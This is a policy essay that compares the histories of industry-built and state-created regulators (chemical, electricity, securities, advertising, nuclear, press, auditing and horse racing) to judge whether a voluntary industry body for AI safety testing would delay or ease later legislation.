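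Responsible Care did not stop legislation. The association expected stricter rules after Bhopal and was working on the programme at about the time Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act. Congress passed the amendments, which made companies list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen and carry out a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that Responsible Care had much in common with these requirements. Vidovic and colleagues cite figures showing that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

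Supporters of industry-first bodies could call this a success, because companies tried out practices that legislators then made compulsory. That may be partly true, but the law might have arrived sooner or been stricter without the programme, and there is no way to observe what would have happened. The experiments suggest that the programme did not block the law partly because it fell far short of including nearly all companies. Its members made most of the industry's output but were only about a tenth of the companies in King and Lenox's sample.

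A voluntary scheme can delay a law even if it doesn't prevent it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of activists, companies and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A two-year delay might be tolerable for a slow-moving pollutant, but it would do more harm in AI, where the models a law was meant to cover might be obsolete by the time it passed.

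### The case that early steps make later law easier

Climate researchers have developed the opposite argument. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) describes policy sequencing, which means choosing early measures partly because they will remove obstacles to stricter ones. One such obstacle is a government's fear that other countries will benefit from its costly efforts without making any of their own.

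Many economists think a price on carbon is the cheapest way to cut emissions, but most governments that adopted one had used other policies first. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes how California and the European Union began by supporting low-carbon technologies. This support created businesses that stood to gain from tougher climate policy, and it lowered the cost of cutting emissions. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) presents a general model of this process, with California and Germany as examples. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) describes the best case as a "green spiral", political scientist Nina Kelsey's term, in which a growing clean energy industry supports stricter policy and that policy helps the industry grow further.

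For some years this theory was persuasive but rested on a few cases. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) then examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policies leading towards carbon pricing. The pattern fits the theory but does not prove it, because a government that cares about the climate might adopt the easy policies first without those policies causing the later ones.

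Sequencing also has risks. Meckling and colleagues warn of lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse, and of excess rent capture, where favoured companies collect more public money than their contribution justifies. An AI body could lock in the first tests its members agree on. If auditors, insurers and procurement rules came to depend on those tests, a legislature would find it hard to replace them with better ones.

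The climate cases are closer to a government starting with mild policies than to an industry starting alone, so they support industry-first bodies less than they may seem to. The early steps in California and Europe were government policies, and they worked by creating companies with an interest in stricter rules. Responsible Care created hardly any such companies. Its members were the companies that the rules would bind, so they had no obvious reason to want more of them.

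### When each effect is likely

A voluntary AI body is most likely to hold back a law if nearly every large developer joins and outsiders cannot judge its work. Legislators would then see a united industry with a plausible programme and have no evidence that the programme was failing. Both conditions are easier to meet in AI than in chemicals. A chemical association would have needed hundreds more members to cover nearly all companies, but an AI body might need fewer than ten members.

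An industry body can also make a law easier to pass. Independent testing firms would earn more if tests became compulsory, so a body that hires many of them creates a lobby for regulation. A body that does all its testing with staff on loan from members creates no such lobby. Members that joined to shape later rules may also support the law. Tests should get cheaper with practice, which would lower the cost of complying with a law and give companies less reason to fight it. A body that publishes its failures also gives legislators evidence they can use to justify a law.

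Founders could apply the sequencing idea more directly by asking what is blocking a law. A voluntary period could remove the obstacle if legislators hesitate because nobody knows which tests work, or because the government has too few people who can run them. Several years of voluntary testing at American companies would probably change little if legislators fear losing ground to China.

### How much of this applies to AI

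The pollution studies covered thousands of plants, and most companies stayed outside the programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members. AI has only a handful of frontier developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that almost all companies in concentrated industries tend to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify.

When accidents are rare, it is even harder to tell whether an industry body works. The larger accident estimate for Responsible Care implies that about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants would have happened without the programme. If six AI developers had serious accidents at that rate, the six together would have one about every four years. A body that cut the rate by 69.3% would lengthen the interval to about 13 years. Nobody could reliably distinguish that success from good luck within a decade, and by then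 the technology would have changed greatly.

Near misses, such as the 44 incidents in METR's report of May 2026, are more common and could provide better statistics. But the counts depend on how hard a company looks and how much it admits. A good incident body would probably increase the number of reported near misses at first, just as careful reporting may have made the members of Responsible Care appear to pollute more.

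It may also help if there are few companies, because each can more easily see what the others do. King and Lenox cite the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, which the researcher Joseph Rees had earlier judged highly successful. The institute had few members, but it also had two advantages that a new AI body would lack. Regulation had reduced competition between the companies, and a federal regulator with the power to punish backed the institute.

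King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can examine individual companies and ensure that penalties follow. They add that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Theirs was possible only because federal law had required chemical plants to report toxic releases since 1987, two years before Responsible Care began.

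## What happened when an industry built a body first and the state empowered it later?

The chemical industry's programme never gained legal force of its own, but several other industry bodies did. Their histories help show whether companies that build a body will still accept it once it can give them orders. Electricity is the most useful case because the industry's own council asked for binding powers after almost thirty years without them.

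### Electricity: a council that asked for penalties

In November 1965, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. Congress considered a bill on grid reliability in 1967 but did not pass it. In 1968, utilities founded their own council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The bill had prompted them to do so, according to NERC's *Milestones* (2014). As First and Faugust recount in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), the council relied entirely on peer pressure and on self-interest, since a fault in one company's network can spread to its neighbours.

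This arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, when electricity markets opened to competition. A utility with a local monopoly could usually pass the cost of reliability on to its customers, but a company with competitors could lose business if it spent more on reliability than they did. In January 1997, NERC's trustees voted unanimously to make its policies compulsory for its regional councils, which until then had only owed their "best efforts". Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997) quotes the board's view that "peer pressure will not be sufficient".

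The vote gave NERC no legal power over companies that refused to comply. Later that year, a panel appointed by NERC recommended an independent board, enforceable standards and federal oversight, a design based heavily on the self-regulatory organisations of the securities industry. In February 1999, NERC's trustees approved a draft law to put this design into effect. Associations of private, public and cooperative utilities supported it, as did large electricity customers.

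Some companies had doubts. Public Utilities Fortnightly quotes an industry representative who thought a serious failure would lead to correction anyway, and asked whether companies wanted the government to do the correcting. In 2001, NERC replaced its 47-member board with ten independent members, although the bill had stalled. *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* (Thomas, 2001) reported alarm in parts of the industry at a self-appointed standard-setter.

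NERC tracked violations of its rules but could not punish them. It recorded 681 in 2000 and put overall compliance at about 90%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability compliance up in 2000, NERC says* (2001). That was a marked improvement on 1999, but on a connected grid the remaining violations can black out everyone else. The Electricity Forum's *North American Electric Reliability Council Warned of Potential Blackout* reports that NERC's president told Congress in 2003 that the rules were not enforceable. It also reports that NERC warned of more numerous and more serious violations days before the grid failed.

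The blackout of August 2003 cut off more than 50 million people and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards contributed directly to it. Two years later, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which adopted NERC's text almost word for word. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which until then had mainly regulated energy markets, certified NERC in 2006. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

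Companies mostly accepted the penalties. The law firm Akin Gump counted 5,115 confirmed violations that NERC had processed by the end of 2012. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, report that companies settled the vast majority of cases and contested fewer than about a dozen before NERC. The law covers well over a thousand companies, but only about 35 have appealed against being on NERC's register. Settling may have been cheaper than fighting, so these figures are stronger evidence that companies complied than that they consented.

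The companies resisted the rules themselves more. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a specific problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. NERC drafts standards with the industry, and each one normally needs two-thirds of the votes in an industry ballot. In its first review, FERC approved 83 of 107 standards but ordered changes to 56 of the 83. By 2016, it had issued 819 such directives. Companies complained that FERC was overruling the experts, and FERC complained about delays. NERC had expected most standards to take a year, but they took nearly two on average.

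In 2010, FERC objected that companies were using the ballot to block changes it had ordered. NERC then changed its rules so that its board could have a compliant draft written if the ballot failed to produce one. In 2023, it extended the board's power to other "extraordinary circumstances". NERC told FERC in 2024 that the wish to avoid compliance risk can stall its standards. An AI body that lets its members vote on tests could have the same problem, because companies that readily agree on voluntary standards may vote more cautiously once a violation carries a fine.

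The grid's record since 2007 is fairly good. Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout and several earlier ones, but no such contact has set off cascading failures since the standards became binding. Large outages still occurred in Florida in 2008 and in the Southwest in 2011, partly because operators did not know what was happening on their systems. First and Faugust acknowledge that the improvement may be partly "sheer luck", a reasonable caution because major blackouts are years apart.

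### Securities: two years of voluntary rules, then a statute

American investment bankers first gained legal backing for their rules during the Depression. After the crash of 1929 had discredited the industry, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write legally enforceable codes. The bankers' association drafted one by the end of that year. In 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the Act and its codes. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* recounts that officials then asked the SEC to enforce the bankers' code, but that the SEC preferred an independent body that would regulate its own members.

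The bankers' code committee became the Investment Bankers Conference in 1936. After only two years, it and the SEC decided that they needed a law. Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill in January 1938. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, the SEC had largely drafted the bill, and a committee drawn mostly from large firms then revised it. This was close to joint founding, although the industry had started the organisation. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered with the SEC under the Maloney Act in 1939.

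The companies knew that if they refused to form their own body, they would face direct regulation, because a 1934 law already let the SEC write rules for dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when Congress passed the Act, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. The arrangement also helped the SEC, which would have needed far more staff to police thousands of small dealers itself.

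The Maloney Act let the association bar its members from giving outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive for many firms. This drew in most of the industry. In 1962, more than twenty years later, about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered broker-dealers were members, but membership did not become universal until Congress made it compulsory in 1983.

The association's worst failure came from its closeness to its members. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market the association owned, were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce the rules against these dealers. The association, which had already begun to separate its regulatory arm from the market, agreed to spend $100 million on better surveillance. In 2007, it took over the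 New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms and became FINRA. Potter's *FINRA* notes this change in a short history that also records court rulings in favour of FINRA's constitutionality.

FINRA has missed large frauds too. A committee of its board found in 2009 that its examiners had overlooked warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. But the SEC, a government agency, also missed warnings about Bernard Madoff, so private control can't explain every failure of this kind. The Nasdaq affair is the better guide for AI, because there the industry body protected a practice that many of its leading members profited from.

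### Advertising: the industry asks for an existing job

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) became a partner of the state without any disaster. The advertising industry set it up in 1962, while a government committee on consumer protection was considering whether advertising needed more legal control. For its first four decades, the ASA handled advertisements in print and other non-broadcast media, and public regulators handled those on television and radio.

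The Communications Act 2003 gave the industry its opportunity by requiring Ofcom, the new regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, to promote effective self-regulation. The advertising and broadcasting industries proposed that the ASA take over broadcast advertising, and Ofcom began consulting the public on the idea in October 2003. The director general of the Advertising Association, quoted in The Media Leader's *Ofcom launches consultation on advertising regulation*, wanted a "one-stop-shop" for complaints in all media. In the first half of 2004, people mistakenly sent the ASA 3,278 complaints about television and radio, which it had to pass on, according to Hansard (2004), the record of debates in Parliament.

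Ofcom approved the plan in May 2004, and the new system opened that November. Ofcom kept a good deal of control. The advertising code needed its approval, and broadcasters still answered to it through their licences, so it could act against a channel that ignored the ASA. Ofcom's *Proposed renewal of the co-regulatory arrangements for the regulation of broadcast advertising* describes a two-year probation for the ASA, followed by eight more years before renewal.

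The companies had little reason to object, since they had asked for the change and broadcasters already had to follow binding rules. Ofcom was apparently satisfied, since it renewed the arrangement in 2014, but the renewal does not show how many misleading advertisements reached the public. A government could easily copy the probation in AI by giving an industry body one task for two years and taking it back if the body did badly, without needing a new law each time.

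### Video on demand: Ofcom takes the powers back

Ofcom tried a similar arrangement for video on demand and ended it within six years. Companies had founded the Association for Television On-Demand in 2003 to run a voluntary code. A European directive then required the UK to regulate these services by law. The association, by then renamed the Authority for Television On Demand (ATVOD), proposed itself as co-regulator, and Ofcom appointed it in March 2010. Its tasks included deciding whether companies had properly notified it of their services.

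The appointment worked well at first. Ofcom reviewed it after two years and found that ATVOD had done its job adequately and that the industry's incentives matched consumers' interests closely enough. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom then loosened its control. ATVOD no longer had to refer certain questions about which services the law covered to Ofcom, or get its approval before issuing guidance.

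Some companies appealed its rulings to Ofcom, and several won. In 2011, for example, Ofcom overturned a ruling that the video section of The Sun newspaper's website fell under the rules. In October 2015, Ofcom announced that it would take the work back from the start of 2016. *Ofcom to take back video-on-demand regulation from ATVOD* (Johnson, 2015) connects the decision with the successful appeals. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom instead cited efficiency and the growing overlap between broadcast and on-demand television.

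Both explanations may be right. If the separate body's decisions often failed on appeal, companies had less reason to defend it, and the duplication was easy to remove. According to Ofcom's *Future regulation of on-demand programme services*, doing the work itself would add so little cost that money left over from ATVOD's fees would probably cover most of it for a year. ATVOD said that consumer complaints had been handled well and that the industry had grown strongly under its regulation, according to Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom to take over VOD regulation from ATVOD* (2015).

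Ofcom kept another industry body, the ASA, as co-regulator for advertising on the same video services, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom brings VoD regulation in-house* (2015). The ASA had decades of practice and a role across all media, while ATVOD had spent seven years as a small voluntary association and did a job that Ofcom could easily take over. An AI body would be less likely to be replaced in the same way if it had skills that the government lacked.

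### Nuclear power: strong compliance without state powers

American nuclear operators founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it never needed powers delegated by the state. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record. In a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Blandford and May think it helped that INPO works with staff at every level, from plant workers to senior executives.

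INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators, who are harder to mislead than outsiders. It gives each plant a confidential numerical grade. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how the heads of the operating companies meet in a closed session once a year and see all the plants ranked from best to worst. This puts peer pressure on executives with low-ranked plants, even those who might ignore a technical report.

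Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the peers' concern to the plants' shared reputation. Insurance reinforced this common interest. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own cover, so each partly insures the others. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that give INPO's grades force. Devanney, a critic of the official regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

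INPO's peer pressure also depended on the state, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every plant and can shut one down. Rees describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and its long record of complaints helped to force out the chief executive soon afterwards.

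Wolak and Taylor treat INPO as one reason for the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. Since Three Mile Island, no American plant has had an accident as serious. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Nuclear power and the grid are useful to compare because some of the same utilities belonged to both INPO and NERC. Both bodies relied on peer pressure, and in both industries one company's failure could hurt the rest. But INPO got strong compliance, while NERC was asking Congress for help. INPO had fewer members, ranked them in front of one another and had the backing of an insurer and a safety regulator. NERC had no federal regulator that could punish a company for breaking its standards. Hassabis's proposed voluntary period for AI would resemble NERC's position more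 than INPO's, at least in the United States, unless the government first gave an agency the power to act against an unsafe developer.

Legal powers might also have made operators less candid with INPO. They can speak frankly to its inspectors partly because the grades stay confidential. FERC, by contrast, has repeatedly refused to let NERC stop publishing minor violations that companies record themselves, because it wants to see how NERC uses its powers. That is a fair demand of a private body that can issue fines, but it makes admitting a mistake less attractive. An AI body that hopes to gain legal powers should probably decide early which reports will stay confidential once it has them, since companies may otherwise withhold information from the start.

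### Did building the body make companies accept its powers?

| Body | What prompted it | Time without state powers | What brought state powers | How companies responded | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | Blackout of 1965 and a failed bill | 1968 to 2007 | Industry's draft law, then the 2003 blackout | Supported the law and mostly settled penalties, but fought over standards | No repeat of the 2003 blackout; slow to write rules |
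| FINRA and its predecessors | Crash of 1929 and the end of the 1933 codes | 1936 to 1939 | Maloney Act, which the SEC and industry shaped together | Most joined; Congress compelled the rest in 1983 | Lasting, with serious failures in the 1990s and 2000s |
| ASA | Possible legal controls on advertising | 1962 to 2004 | Industry's request after a new law | Asked for the change | Ofcom renewed its role in 2014 |
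| ATVOD | A voluntary code for a new service | 2003 to 2010 | European directive | Several appealed successfully | Ofcom took its functions back in 2016 |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | Since 1979 | None | All operators joined, and most complied under peer pressure | Good, with a strong regulator behind it |

Supporters of industry-first bodies can argue that companies obey a body more willingly if they built it. But companies may instead give in when a disaster or a law forces them to, and might have accepted a government body just as readily. In that case, we would expect companies to resist state powers until the disaster happens or the law becomes certain.

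The history of NERC contradicts that prediction. Its members and their trade associations supported binding standards more than four years before the 2003 blackout, while Congress was failing to make them law. The blackout persuaded legislators, but the industry was already in favor, probably in part because it had written the standards itself and knew who would enforce them.

But the same companies had owned the council for almost thirty years without asking Congress for penalties. They changed their minds when competition made voluntary compliance expensive, which gave careful utilities a reason to want the law to bind their rivals. That motive could be strong in AI, where developers have blamed competitors for their own weaker promises. But developers could have the same motive without having built the body, and a careful developer might support a government agency for the same reason.

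The securities dealers fit the rival explanation better. They had run their own organisation for only two years, and the SEC already had the power to write rules for them directly. They accepted a supervised body mainly because the SEC would otherwise probably have regulated them by itself. Their organisation became a lasting regulator after a much shorter voluntary period than NERC's, which suggests that a long one isn't necessary.

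In British advertising, companies welcomed a state-backed body even though no disaster had prompted it. But the handover mostly changed who enforced duties that broadcasters already had, so it is weak evidence that companies will accept new ones. ATVOD was a harder test because it involved new legal duties. Some companies fought its decisions even though it had industry origins and the certainty of a law behind it, which are supposed to make companies accept such a body. The law also covered businesses that had not founded ATVOD, such as newspaper publishers.

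That last difficulty could easily arise in AI. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build a body and a legislature later makes its rules binding on everyone, Meta or a new developer will feel no more ownership of it than of a government agency. It may even trust the body less, because its competitors wrote the tests. The founders' goodwill would still be useful, but the companies that most need persuading would not share it.

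Building a body first seems to give companies more influence over the form of state powers than over whether they get them. NERC wrote much of its own statute, and the bankers revised theirs. A disaster or a new law more often decided the timing. A body that starts without a date for the handover may therefore wait a long time for legal force, even if its members want it. NERC waited six years after its trustees agreed on a text, and the worst blackout in American history happened during that time.

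### The bodies that left no trace

These cases are a biased sample. Researchers and journalists write about FINRA and INPO because both lasted and became powerful, while an industry code that lapsed may leave few records. Industries wrote more than 500 codes under the 1933 Act. The bankers' code is well known because it led to FINRA, but few people study the hundreds that led to nothing after the Supreme Court's ruling.

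Most of the surviving bodies also had a government regulator that could step in, which may explain why they survived. The SEC, Ofcom and the NRC could each regulate companies directly if the industry's body failed. The exception, NERC, struggled until Congress gave FERC a similar role. The success rate would almost certainly be lower if we counted every industry that promised to build a safety body, including those whose members never agreed on a charter. We don't know how much lower, because nobody seems to have a complete list.

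## What happened when the state created a body before the industry accepted it?

A government that creates a body without waiting for companies has to decide whether companies must join. After a newspaper scandal, Britain created a voluntary scheme and relied on incentives to attract members, but nearly all the large publishers stayed out. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States put auditors under a compulsory regulator, and they have obeyed it for more than twenty years. A 2020 law also put American horse racing under a compulsory authority, but parts of the sport are still fighting it.

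### British newspapers: a scheme the large publishers refused

In July 2011, the British public learned that the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had intercepted the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The paper closed within a week, and the prime minister appointed a judge, Brian Leveson, to lead a public inquiry. His report of November 2012 recommended that the press continue to regulate itself, but through a body independent of the publishers.

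The government put this into effect in October 2013 with a Royal Charter that all the main parties supported. The charter provided for a Press Recognition Panel to check whether a self-regulator meets 29 criteria, which cover matters such as independence, funding and cheap arbitration for people with a legal claim against a newspaper. A self-regulator that passes becomes an "approved regulator". The panel doesn't regulate newspapers itself. Applying for approval is voluntary for self-regulators, as is joining one for publishers.

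Most of the press had not agreed to this. Discover Leveson recounts that publishers' representatives tried to get a charter on their own terms during four months of cross-party talks, and that an industry body then went to court to get its own charter and failed. The publishers instead founded the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014, eight weeks before the panel was created. IPSO's chairman told a parliamentary committee that seeking approval was pointless when all its members "have set their face" against it, according to the News Media Association's *Sir Alan Moses Confirms IPSO Will Not Seek Charter Recognition*. By 2018, IPSO covered more than 95% of national newspaper circulation.

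Only a small rival, Impress, applied to the panel, which approved it in October 2016. The publishers' trade association challenged the approval in court and lost. In 2022, Press Gazette's *IPSO v Impress* counted 110 publishers in Impress and 89 in IPSO. But Impress's members published only 190 titles, none of them a big national one, while IPSO's published about 2,600. The Guardian and the Financial Times joined neither.

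### Why the penalty for staying out never started

Parliament had expected publishers to need encouragement, so it included two incentives in the Crime and Courts Act 2013. One exposed publishers outside an approved regulator to exemplary damages, extra damages that punish deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. This rule took effect in November 2015, but publishers have largely avoided the risk by settling claims, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2025).

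The other incentive, section 40, was much stronger. In English courts, the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher outside an approved regulator would normally pay both sides' costs even if it won, while a member would normally pay none even if it lost. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Consultation on the Leveson Inquiry and Its Implementation* (2018) quotes an editor whose newspaper had won three large libel cases in three years. Under section 40, those wins would have cost it more than £6.5 million.

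Section 40 needed an approved regulator for publishers to join, and none existed when Parliament passed the Act. The UK Government's *Assessment of Impacts* gives this as the reason the section did not take effect immediately. Unlike the rule on damages, section 40 had no fixed start date, so a minister had to decide to bring it into force.

This gave publishers considerable control over the timing. As long as they put their efforts into IPSO and nobody else won approval, ministers had a reason to wait. In April 2016, the Culture Secretary told Parliament that the government had still not decided. In Hansard's *Press Regulation* (2016), an MP replied that an earlier minister had promised the incentive as a key part of the reforms.

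The approval of Impress removed the obstacle, but by then most national newspapers belonged to IPSO. A penalty meant to bring publishers into the scheme would now have applied to almost all the large ones. A week after the approval, the government opened a consultation on whether to start section 40 or repeal it. Newspapers printed coupons for readers to send in, and 79% of the 174,730 responses favoured repeal.

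In its reply, the government argued that section 40 could discourage investigative journalism because so few publishers had joined an approved regulator. The publishers' refusal to join had become an argument against penalising them for it. The governing Conservatives had already promised repeal in their 2017 manifesto. Parliament repealed section 40 in May 2024, just before an election, and the Labour opposition let the repeal through.

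The large publishers' refusal to join fits the bargaining model. In 2013, the penalty may have looked likely to take effect, but the chance fell with each year of delay and was probably close to zero after the 2017 manifesto. Joining still meant accepting outside checks and offering arbitration that made claims cheaper to bring, so a large publisher that joined alone would have taken on burdens its competitors avoided.

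Section 40 might have failed even if it had taken effect. Most publications said they would never join an approved regulator, and 46% of consultation respondents thought the penalty would not persuade publishers to join, while 12% thought it would. But newspapers had encouraged many of these responses, and a company that wants a law repealed has good reason to say it would not work. The large publishers could also have changed IPSO to meet the criteria for approval, which might have been easier than paying their opponents' legal costs.

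They resisted partly on principle, because a regulator with state backing could threaten press freedom. AI companies would have a weaker principled objection to safety tests, so they might resist a voluntary government scheme less stubbornly. But they would make the same calculation about a penalty that might never take effect.

IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it has never issued a fine or opened a standards investigation. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) reports that IPSO upheld fewer than 1% of the complaints it recorded in each of the last three years. IPSO replies in Press Gazette's *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO* that this figure includes complaints outside its remit and many about the same article. It upheld 53 of the 115 complaints it ruled on in 2025. The low percentage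 therefore proves little, but eleven years without a fine suggest that publishers do not need to fear the body they built. IPSO says it gets publishers to fix problems before a fine is necessary.

The Culture Secretary criticised IPSO's record in March 2026 but promised to be cautious about regulating the press. In June, more than a decade after the charter, the Press Recognition Panel was still seeking an incentive for publishers to join an approved regulator. In its *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026), the panel asked Parliament to reserve certain legal privileges, and any future right to prominence online, for publishers that belong to one.

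### American auditors: a regulator they could not refuse

Auditors check the accounts that investors rely on. Before 2002, American audit firms mostly policed themselves, and the large firms reviewed one another's work. Enron's collapse discredited this system. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act passed by overwhelming majorities, according to a letter from founding and former board members described in Thomson Reuters' *Former board members speak out against legislative effort to eliminate PCAOB*.

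The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the SEC. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company whose shares trade publicly in the United States. The board sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers pay a levy that provides most of the board's money, so audit firms can't weaken it by withholding fees.

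This gave audit firms almost no choice, because a firm that refused to register would lose all its listed clients. A newspaper could ignore the Press Recognition Panel with few consequences. Congress also enacted these powers within a year of Enron's collapse, while in Britain more than five years passed between the start of the newspaper scandal and the approval of Impress.

Researchers have found signs that the inspections improved audits. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under the new regime at different times. They found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news once the regime applied, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom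 the board could not inspect because governments had kept its inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that clients might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not.

These measures are indirect, because outsiders can't see how carefully an auditor worked. Lamoreaux's comparison is still useful for AI because it concerns the right to inspect rather than the auditors' willingness to cooperate. If the same holds for AI, an evaluation body with a legal right to inspect could improve a developer's conduct even if the developer never wanted it there.

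The firms have complied without fully accepting the board's authority. A firm can register and open its files to inspectors but still drag out a disciplinary case. By law, the board must keep such a case confidential until it ends. The SEC's chief accountant said in March 2026 that firms therefore try to "slow roll" these cases to put off disclosure for years, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

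Audit firms had little standing to object in 2002, but they later became more critical. International Accounting Bulletin links much of the criticism to Erica Williams, who as chair introduced stricter standards and won record fines. Prentice quotes Jacob Frenkel, a lawyer who defends audit firms, calling the board "a thoughtful experiment gone really bad". Frenkel was especially concerned about small firms, which find the cost of oversight harder to bear.

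Politicians had also turned against the board. An earlier White House plan would have merged it into the SEC by 2022, but Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman who had encouraged the idea, admitted that Congress was unlikely to agree, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*. Republicans came much closer in 2025. A House committee approved abolition by 30 votes to 22 on party lines, as The Accountant reported, and the full House narrowly passed it as part of a large tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025) describes a similar draft in the Senate.

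The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on what a budget bill may contain, ruled against the provision to abolish it on procedural grounds (Bramwell, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*). If the board had been abolished, the SEC would have taken over its work, so audit firms would still have faced oversight. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, nevertheless opposed the transfer.

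The SEC has since changed the board without any new law. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52% (SEC, 2026). It also appointed a new chair, Jim Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, one of the largest audit firms. In March, the SEC began hiring for its own group to pursue auditors, which might take over the board's enforcement work, according to the National Law Review. In April, Logothetis reopened parts of a delayed standard on how firms control the quality of their audits, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

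*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August the board was planning to close the office that represents investors. The board was still operating in October, when it published a revised agenda for its standards. These changes may make the board more efficient, and a former auditor knows the work. But they also show that compulsory membership and a guaranteed levy don't protect a body from its own supervisor. Companies that can't leave a regulator can still benefit when a new government weakens it.

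### Horse racing: compulsory rules and continuing resistance

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) is a private body that Congress empowered in 2020 to set national rules on track safety and doping, which individual states had regulated. It can issue subpoenas, suspend people and impose fines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, supervises HISA and approves its budget each year.

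Some states and associations of horse owners and trainers never accepted the authority. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Liz Murrill applauds court victory for Louisiana horsemen* describes years of joint resistance by the state and its racing industry. Appeal courts disagree on whether the authority is constitutional, but it was still in force in June 2026.

Resisting the authority has hurt Texas much more than Louisiana. Texas has stayed outside the authority, so its tracks can't send broadcasts of their races to betting outlets in other states. Louisiana's tracks still can, because a court order prevents the authority from enforcing its rules there, as Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* explains. Unlike section 40, the penalty on Texas is in force, and Texas has accepted the loss. A penalty in force may therefore be necessary for general compliance, but it won't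 persuade an opponent that cares more about independence than money or expects the courts to strike down the law.

The safety record is encouraging but hard to attribute to the authority. Tracks under its rules had 1.04 racing deaths per 1,000 starts in 2025, nearly 50% below the national rate in 2009, according to HISA (2026). The authority did not exist for much of that period. Its first-quarter rate fell from 1.35 in 2023 to 0.84 in 2024 and was 0.85 in 2025, according to Horse Racing Nation's *HISA report shows little change in racing-related death rate*. But the full-year rate rose from 0.90 in 2024 to 1.04 in 2025.

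American tracks outside the authority had 1.21 deaths per 1,000 starts in 2025, so the death rate at tracks under its rules was about 14% lower. Thoroughbred Daily News' *2025 Equine Injury Metrics Show Lowest Rate of Fatal Injury Since 2009* reports that tracks that voluntarily publish their injury figures had 0.95 deaths per 1,000 starts, against 1.14 at tracks that don't, a gap of about 17%. Publishing figures can hardly explain a gap that large by itself, so the tracks that publish are probably more careful in other ways. Tracks under the authority may also differ from the rest in ways besides its rules, so the 14% difference calls for some caution.

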